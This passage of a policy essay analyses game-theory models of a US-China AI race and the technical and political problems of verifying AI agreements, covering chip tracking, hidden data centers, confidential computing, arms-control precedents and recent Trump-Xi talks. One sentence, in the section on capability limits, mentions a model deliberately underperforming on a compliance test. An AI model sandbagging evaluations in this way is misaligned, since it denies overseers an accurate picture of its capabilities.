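| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A does better by building, whether B also builds (−1 instead of −2) or not (1 instead of 0).

Using the bombs is a different game. Suppose each country can retaliate after an attack, though less effectively than if it had struck first.

| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
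| A strikes | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Now A prefers to refrain if B refrains, and to strike only if it expects B to strike. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, and both sides prefer the peaceful one. Katzke and Futerman see a "trust dilemma" with the same structure in the AI race.

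In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a treaty, so the treaty needs penalties that outweigh the gain. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the treaty as long as it believes the other will, so diplomats mainly have to reassure each side that the other will comply.

The forum post works out which game describes the AI race. Suppose that losing control would be *k* times as bad as winning would be good, compared with nobody building superintelligence. The race is then a stag hunt if the winner's chance of losing control is above 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). That threshold is 50 percent if *k* is 1 and 10 percent if *k* is 9. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash's claim is true only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

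This cutoff doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. But the worse losing would be, the surer a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Suppose the chance of losing control is 15 percent and *k* is 9. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back once it is about 63 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be about 84 percent sure. Fear of Chinese domination therefore makes the United States harder to reassure, but it doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

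One reader of the post objected that leaders might value winning far more than this, for example because they hope superintelligence would save them from aging and death. That would lower *k* and could restore the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why close rivals take more risks

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the best-known model of an AI race, "Racing to the Precipice", in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out its structure:

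1. Each team has a capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins.
3. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
4. A disaster leaves every team with 0.

A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. Each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward the winner, so a team with full enmity gets nothing from a rival's safe victory.

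When the teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is full, the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead. If it is 0.2 ahead and chooses a safety level above 0.2, a rival that gives up all precautions will beat it. The leader therefore chooses 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the model gives these average risks:

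| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | Full | 80 percent | 83 percent |
| 2 | Half | 0 | 42 percent |

Having more teams raises the danger because the top two are likely to be closer together. Knowing where they stand also raises it, because teams that can see they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less to gain from each cut.

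The percentages are far too high to use as forecasts, partly because of the assumed payoffs. With full enmity, a disaster is exactly as bad for a team as losing, although most people would consider human extinction worse. A team that is behind therefore loses nothing by taking more risk.

Knowing a rival's capability is also less harmful in a race that luck can decide. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer if it shows that the two states are far apart, or more dangerous if it shows that they are close. They find that, on balance, public knowledge of capabilities makes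 a race safer unless the race is very decisive. Armstrong and his colleagues assume the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins.

American and Chinese models are only months apart by most published measures, so better information about capabilities could be dangerous if each government believes that a lead of months would bring lasting dominance. Someone who doubts that it would has less reason to worry about sharing such information.

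### How the date of AGI affects cooperation

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two equal countries would speed up their AGI programs at the expense of safety. In their model, the country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country speeds up, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to its normal pace while its rival speeds up has a chance *x* of being first, which is below one-half. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if

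**(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c***

With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.3 for *x*, the left side, a country's expected gain from speeding up alone, is 16. Both countries speed up if the shared loss is 8, but if it is 20, a joint decision to keep to the normal pace is also stable.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until someone gets AGI. Each country can threaten to speed up permanently if the other does. Suppose their choices don't affect what they earn from AI in the meantime. A country that cheats gets its expected gain of 16 only if AGI arrives before the other responds, but it bears the loss from a permanent race. With a shared loss of 8, cooperation is stable if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 50 percent, even though the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if the countries chose only once.

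A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. The threat of a response therefore works best when AGI is still far off and countries can detect cheating quickly. If two governments wait to make a deal until AGI might be only months away, they would find it much harder to enforce.

Income from AI before AGI can also give a country a reason to break the deal. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country earns 10 more per round by speeding up alone, cheating is again the better choice in this example. Faster releases bring in customers, so this is a realistic problem.

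A country in this model always speeds up if it expects its rival to. The shared cost is the same whether one or both speed up, so holding back alone makes no one safer. The researchers list this assumption about the shared cost as one of many simplifications. Another RAND author, Root (2026), finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that dangers which accumulate as countries race could create conditions for cooperation.

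### How much fear it takes to pause

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad losing control would have to be for a self-interested country to stop racing. Their paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review. Two countries each choose once between racing and pausing, and five quantities decide what is rational:

- *C* is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
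- *W* is the winner's advantage. A country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, so at a *W* of 1 it gets nothing.
- *s* is the safety level of a country that races. They set it at 0.85, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that country wins. Pausing has a safety level of 1.
- *σ* (sigma) is uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability decides who wins.
- *B* is the boost a country gets from racing, equal to (1 − *s*) ÷ *σ*.

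A country should pause, provided that its rival also pauses, if

***C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × P(lose) − 1**

It should pause even if its rival races if

***C* ≥ [*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (*e*^*B* − 1) × P(lose) − 1**

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and P(lose) is the country's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. The value of *C* at which a country starts to pause is its joint-pause threshold in the first formula and its lone-pause threshold in the second.

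If two equally capable countries with a *W* of 1 and a *σ* of 0.1 both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A country that races against a paused rival wins about 82 percent of the time, but winning this way carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which falls below 0.5 once *C* exceeds the joint-pause threshold of about 1.6.

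If its rival is racing, a country that pauses cuts its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. It reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the reckless rival will usually win. The country therefore has to fear catastrophe much more before pausing makes sense. The threshold for pausing alone is about 8.9.

Below 1.6, only racing by both countries is stable. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both racing together and pausing together are stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does. The same formulas give the thresholds for other cases:

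| Case | Joint-pause threshold | Lone-pause threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal countries, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal countries, more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A country that leads by 0.1 (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its rival, which trails by 0.1 | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Both kinds of pause are easier when there is less to gain from winning, so doubts about whether the winner would get a decisive advantage matter here too. More uncertainty also helps, because extra speed does less to improve a side's chances when luck plays a larger part.

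The trailing country has higher thresholds for pausing because it has less to lose by racing. With a gap of 0.1, it would win only 27 percent of the time if both paused, while the leader would win 73 percent. The trailing country may therefore keep racing at a risk of catastrophe that would lead its rival to pause.

If the lead is larger, only the leader may pause. With a gap of 0.2 and a *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader holds back because it will probably win anyway. The trailing country races, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up.

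These results complicate Amodei's plan to widen the American lead. In this model, a longer lead makes the United States more willing to pause, but it also gives China more reason to take risks.

### What changes when the assumptions do

The 15 percent risk is a judgment by Roussel and colleagues. They chose it because median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 surveyed researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those answers are guesses about AI in general and don't measure how much more dangerous a race is than a pause, the quantity the model requires.

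In the formulas, the safety level also sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. If the risk falls to 5 percent, the speed gain shrinks too, and the thresholds become about 2.9 and 5.2. The model therefore can't represent a government that thinks racing is much faster and almost safe, which is roughly how Trump sees it. If racing kept its full speed gain but carried only a 1 percent risk, equal countries would have a joint-pause threshold of about 38 and a lone-pause threshold of about 171.

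Another problem is that "pausing" here is closer to running a careful project than to observing a moratorium. The two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, even when both pause, so one of them always builds superintelligence. A country that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of beating a rival that races.

Suppose instead that a country that pauses cannot win, and that a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each side because nobody wins or loses. The joint-pause threshold then rises from 1.6 to about 2.3. There is no longer a lone-pause threshold, because a country that pauses alone is certain to lose and still faces the full 15 percent risk from its rival. Racing is therefore the better response to a racing rival, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

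*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a large enough first-mover advantage makes players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This can happen when a player thinks its own restraint won't reduce the shared danger, so the danger doesn't affect its choice.

Restraint by one side reduces the danger only if a second project adds risk. If each project had an independent 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two would bring the total to about 28 percent. The lone-pause threshold would then reappear at about 2.8, even if a paused country could never win. A similar point appears in the author's reply to a reader of the forum post: if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, each side may prefer to pause whatever the other does. So it matters a great deal whether the first superintelligence would stop all later ones, which nobody knows.

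The model also assumes that both countries consider losing control equally bad. If they don't, the less worried government can prevent a joint pause. Suppose the United States puts *C* at 1 and China puts it at 5, and the countries are otherwise equal, with a *W* of 1 and a *σ* of 0.1. Both will race, because the United States races whatever China does, and China would join a pause but won't pause alone.

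### Races in which each side can respond

Real governments and companies can change their choices over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' full speed. A disaster can end both companies' profits at any time, but only while the best AI is beyond what safety research can handle.

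They find that low risk leads to racing and that high risk rules out permanent all-out racing as a stable strategy. At intermediate risk, the companies can end up either racing or "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety research. With their example profit figures and safety research at half of full speed, pacing becomes stable once the effective disaster rate reaches 0.5 per unit of time, and racing stops being stable above 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of full speed, these cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company gains less by running ahead of it. Faster safety research could therefore make restraint easier to sustain as well as making AI safer directly.

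Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before progress becomes visible is short enough. A company's public releases may therefore be poor evidence that it is holding back.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), studies companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may rationally continue until disaster is certain. They then add the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. In one of their numerical examples, a company that sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational will always race to ruin. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing to ruin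 are both possible. Above 17 percent, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever.

These percentages are low because the example makes disaster very likely. But they show that rational players don't need complete trust when the danger is great enough.

In this model, faster detection helps a company that stops first, since its rival will soon notice and may follow. But it also gives each company a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. At some levels of trust, a moderate improvement in detection therefore makes a deal to stop together fail, and only a much larger improvement makes stopping first worthwhile. Even if the companies agreed on a fixed date, each would still need a reason not to wait for the other.

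Both papers are about companies that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments have other aims, and a president may leave office before a promised punishment takes effect.

### Which game Washington and Beijing are playing

Several of these models include a consistent set of assumptions under which joint restraint is stable, which is enough to refute the claim that racing must be rational for any self-interested country. Restraint can also fail in these models, even when both governments fear disaster, if each expects the other to race.

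These calculations can't show which set of assumptions is true. Someone who thinks catastrophe means human extinction can easily reach the joint-pause threshold of 1.6, since it requires only that catastrophe be 1.6 times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. Someone who thinks a rival's permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction puts *C* at 0 and races. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe also range from almost nothing to well above 15 percent.

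Whether a country races depends on what its leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Much of that evidence predates Trump's return to office, and he dismisses such fears.

Each model also treats a country as one decision-maker. An American president may want to pause even as companies compete for customers and the next election approaches, and Chinese companies may want superintelligence more than the Chinese government does. A deal that is rational for both countries can still fail if people inside one of them gain by breaking it.

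When racing and restraint are both stable, the outcome depends on what each government expects of the other, so it can't be predicted from the mathematics alone. A government that announces that its rival will never stop makes the race more likely.

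## Whether rivals can agree on limits and check them

Even if the United States and China both preferred joint restraint, each would need a way to check that the other was complying. An agreement could limit compute, capabilities or military uses, or just require governments to report incidents, and some of these terms are much easier to verify than others.

Most proposals limit compute, because inspectors can count chips but not algorithms. The parties might cap the size of a training run or the construction of new data centers. But better algorithms get more out of each chip, so a cap that is strict enough this year may be too loose in three years.

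A limit on capabilities more directly addresses the dangers people fear. The parties might agree not to build a model that can design a pathogen or do AI research by itself, and test each new model to check. They would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, and that it didn't deliberately underperform on the test.

Checking compliance with rules on military use would require an army to let its rival examine the software in its weapons. Even if the software passed inspection, the army could install another version the next day. Reporting incidents would require the least of governments, but a government can keep quiet about an accident that embarrasses it.

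*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses how well states could check compliance with several kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | If states adopted it today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Checkable, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
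| Pool resources for a shared goal | Checkable | Checkable |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | Not checkable | Perhaps |
| Regulate what data centers compute | Not checkable | Checkable |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers can spread a training run across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. Even under these assumptions, they are optimistic about data centers, provided governments pay for the work. They say that without political will, most AI computation will remain impossible to verify.

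### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

New chips are the easiest part to track. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using ASML's machines, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the special memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a known data center. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this would work for now, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. China would also have to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips.

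Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but its catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others but would still miss about a million.

How much a hidden data center matters depends on its size and the treaty's cap on training runs. Four draft agreements would ban runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, in the two loosest. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on visibility with a rough calculation of how long a secret run would take. It measures clusters in H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, and assumes that each chip performs 4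 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Size of cluster | Could outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Hard to hide, though they can't rule it out | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 H100s | Mostly, unless the owner conceals it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Its cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
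| 100 H100s | It fits in a 12-meter container | 10 months | 8 years | About 800 years |

A strict cap is therefore much harder to enforce than a loose one. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could exceed the strictest limit in a few days but could hardly reach the loosest. The strictest draft also calls for monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and satellites could not find clusters near that size. A loose cap is easier to check, but it lets developers train much stronger models without having to hide the work.

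The figure of 10,000 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts, is based on one study of satellite images. The study's software found every data center above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones in the study. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could have satellite detection ready within a year and could also look for underground construction. They warn that an owner might defeat a chip's location tracker by tampering with it or faking the GPS signal.

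### Seeing what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now and as having the strongest precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already combines inspections with cameras, satellite images and accounts of declared nuclear material. But visits take a lot of staff and don't provide continuous monitoring. Counting the chips in a rack also doesn't show whether they are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model.

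Recent Nvidia chips can help with verification because they support confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed environment and proves which program it ran without revealing the data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have used such technology to run jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organization. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks companies and regulators could use this method widely today. He wouldn't rely on it for state secrets, because its designers didn't build it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

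Building new security features into chips would take years. Nvidia and Huawei might have to redesign their products, and older chips would stay in use for a long time. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have trouble confirming that an American verification feature wasn't also a spying tool for Washington.

Separate devices attached to a data center's network cables avoid part of that problem. They don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could build them together, and Harack and colleagues think that might take only several months of focused effort. They describe a system that would work roughly like this if the United States were checking China:

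1. While a Chinese data center runs a job, the devices turn the data passing through them into short codes. Each code identifies a piece of data without revealing it.
2. China later brings the full data to a neutral data center that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, so China can't substitute a harmless job.
4. They then run American tests on the data, for example to see whether a training run broke the limit. The tests stay secret too, so China can't prepare for them.
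5. Only the result leaves the building.

Nobody has built this system at scale. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, propose power meters as a further check, because a data center that uses more electricity than its declared work requires is probably doing undeclared work. They expect that a state could get around the chip features and the external devices until engineers solve many problems.

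They therefore also recommend methods that depend on people, such as protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and spying. Governments could start these with little preparation. A frontier model takes a large team to build, and one unhappy engineer might expose a secret project. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who informed on a state project would be taking an enormous risk.

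### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Biden and Xi reached the earliest of the understandings on November 16, 2024, at a summit in Lima. Both governments affirmed in their written accounts that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country is known to have planned to give up that control, so the promise required little of them, and they created no way to check it.

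Under Trump, the two governments returned to the subject through a series of summits largely about trade. He met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, those two meetings together led to an agreement to improve communication on AI risks.

Most of the known detail comes from September, when the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the risks and benefits of AI. The next meeting was due by November. The White House also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments hadn't explained which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,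 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, The Straits Times still reported that the governments had agreed "in principle to explore" a plan to notify each other of incidents.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In a speech there, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and said "we have to be careful", according to VOA. The next day in Washington he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. In the Epoch Times report *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Frudd (2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump seems to oppose global rules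 while leaving room for a bargain with Xi.

In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination to manage AI's risks and keep the technology under human control. It didn't mention American chip restrictions, although the United States had tightened them days earlier and China had threatened countermeasures.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most concrete result, telling CNBC on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed on human control of military AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing it in two ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

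If the rule requires humans to take part in every decision, it might affect automatic air defenses and drones that choose their own targets. If it covers only the launch of major operations, it changes very little, since presidents and generals already make those decisions. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons go further. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In a VOA report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

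Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they already have tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce to settle. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that one measure of success would be whether the earlier agreements turn into working arrangements.

None of the announced results limits compute, the one thing inspectors might be able to check within a few years. The two governments have instead discussed incident reports, which commit them to little, and military decisions, which are the hardest to verify. It is normal for rivals to begin this way, but these talks do not show whether either government would accept a real limit.

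### Lessons from arms control

Skeptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and joined it in 1975. Meanwhile, it was secretly building the largest biological weapons program in history, using a civilian organization called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. The West learned how large the program was only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

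The convention had no inspections, so the case shows what happens to a treaty without verification. It also shows the danger of relying on whistleblowers, since the program employed tens of thousands of people and it still took 14 years for one of them to reveal its scale. An AI agreement that could miss a violation for even one year would probably be useless.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had a much better record. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles within four years, and each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked much the same in its canister. Inspectors could tell them apart without opening the canister because the SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead. The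 treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the INF Treaty to argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that have no equivalent for AI. This is a strong objection to treaties on AI weapons or on what a model can do, but a weaker one to limits on compute, because chips, electricity and waste heat can all be measured.

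Software complicates even limits on chips. A laboratory could obey them all and use its permitted compute to find algorithms that need fewer chips. The treaty would then have to keep lowering its cap until it covered clusters too small to find. Governments could also try to restrict the research itself, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores. According to its impact statement, work on verifying such restrictions could also serve as a guide to evading them.

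The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify compliance can also make a country less secure. An inspector who maps a data center learns where to aim a missile or a cyberattack. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that an agreement can become harder to keep over time. He models a pause in which two countries, one six months behind the other, stop advancing their AI models but keep installing chips, with compute doubling every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up secretly if it started when the pause began, but less than six if it started two years later. As the time available to detect cheating shrinks, the countries need more monitoring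 to deter it. In his main example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

The number of months depends on values Gan chose for illustration, but the mechanism is plausible and creates a problem for long pauses. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, about three times as long as Gan's main example allows. Since the growth of compute limits how long a pause can last, a pause that also stopped the construction of new data centers should last longer. Wenger's proposal to cap their electricity use would therefore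 make a pause easier to maintain, in addition to slowing AI directly.

An agreement also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None specifies when its purpose has been achieved, though most include rules for how a country may leave. Finke recommends a limit, for a fixed period, on the compute used to train a model, which would slow AI development without stopping it. The countries would set up a new organization at the start, and after the period ended it would specify the conditions for raising the limit. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data center so far took to construct.

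Detecting a violation may not stop it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. If one side cheated on an AI agreement, the obvious response would be for the other to restart its own program, but that threat is a strong deterrent only if the cheater wouldn't already be far ahead.

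The hopeful case is that enemies have accepted intrusive checks when they feared the alternative more. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for decades before agreeing to them in the 1980s. After the Cuban missile crisis, most of the world came to accept IAEA inspections that governments would earlier have considered an affront to their sovereignty. Losing control of AI would harm both sides, as nuclear war would, and a treaty between two leading powers would need the agreement of few parties.

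That precedent depends on fear, which the two governments don't yet show to the same degree. The nuclear checks also took years to negotiate and build, while AI changes within months. Governments that may want an agreement later would therefore have to fund verification technology now, which they could do without deciding whether to slow AI development. If they wait for a crisis, they will have inspectors and satellites but no trusted way to see what a data center is computing.

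### What other countries can contribute

The United States and China couldn't run such a system alone. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make the machines, chips and memory that inspectors would track, so their governments could block sales to any buyer that rejected monitoring. Countries that host foreign data centers, such as Malaysia, would have to open them to inspection, or developers could move forbidden work there. A country that both sides trust could host the neutral data center. Britain has already helped test confidential verification, and the blogger tomsmilton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that it should specialize in the field. He notes that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing.
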